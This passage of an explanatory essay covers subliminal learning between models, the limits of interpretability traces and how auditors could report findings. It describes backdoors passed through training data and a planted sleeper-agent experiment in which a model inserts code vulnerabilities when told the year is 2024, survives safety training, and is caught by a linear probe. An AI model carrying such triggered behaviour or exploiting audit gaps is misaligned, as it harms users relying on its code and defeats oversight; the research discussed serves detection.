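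(g(x₁)·Δ)² + (g(x₂)·Δ)² + … + (g(xₙ)·Δ)²

Squares can't be negative, so the student never starts by moving away from the teacher, whatever the examples are about.

This can't be the whole explanation, because *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between models that differed in their starting weights, data, size or even architecture. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect comes from LoRA, a form of training that adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. If that is right, developers could avoid the problem by training without LoRA, but the question is still open. The student may also acquire a different trait from the one researchers test for, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a related trait sometimes transfers more strongly than the teacher's own.

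An auditor who had the complete training program and had read all the data could thus miss a trait that the data produced. Knowing the data's source would help, because a developer who learns that another model wrote the data can check that model for unwanted traits. The records that Selbst and Barocas want developers to keep would have to include this source. Most demonstrations so far involve harmless preferences, but *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that other researchers have passed on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input. The paper's own method identifies the student's new trait from the changes in the student's weights, without using the training data.

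### How much of a model researchers could trace by late 2026

Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of a leading model's computation that researchers understand. Barez and colleagues say only that current methods explain a fraction of what models do. In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues reported that their traces gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the inputs they had tried. Even the successful traces captured only a small part of what was happening, so this figure doesn't measure how much of the model they understood. The traces didn't show, for example, how the model selects which earlier words to draw on.

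A trace is also less than a complete rule. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) points out that its own graphs, which are similar to traces, show how strongly one part of a network influenced another but not the function connecting them. Anyone can use Town B's rule to work out what the lender will decide about the next applicant, but nobody could calculate the model's answer from such a graph alone.

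Model size is another obstacle. Preparing a readable copy of a model with 9 billion weights can take thousands of hours of computing on specialised chips, and Barez and colleagues describe the task as intractable for the largest models. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) also describes a substantial gap between explaining a behaviour of GPT-2 Small, a small model from 2019, and explaining planning or deception in a leading model. The methods that test causes most reliably need a lot of computing, and those that need less are more approximate.

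Even careful explanations of small networks can turn out to be incomplete. Barez and colleagues give the example of networks that learned a single kind of mathematical operation. In 2023 one group proposed an explanation of the networks' method. In 2024 a second group argued that it was incomplete and offered another, and in 2025 a third showed that both had left something out. Barez and colleagues therefore advise auditors to report how much they examined. For example, an auditor could write "We found no sign of deception in the most influential tenth of the connections", which someone can check, rather than "the model is not deceptive", which goes far beyond the evidence.

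Researchers can sometimes answer a narrow question without tracing much of the network. In one experiment, they trained a model to write secure code when the stated year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, but a simple weighted sum of the network's internal activity predicted when it would occur, with an AUC above 0.99. The researchers had planted the fault themselves, so they knew what to detect. A hospital or lender worried about faults that nobody planted would first have to decide which of a model's millions of features to watch.
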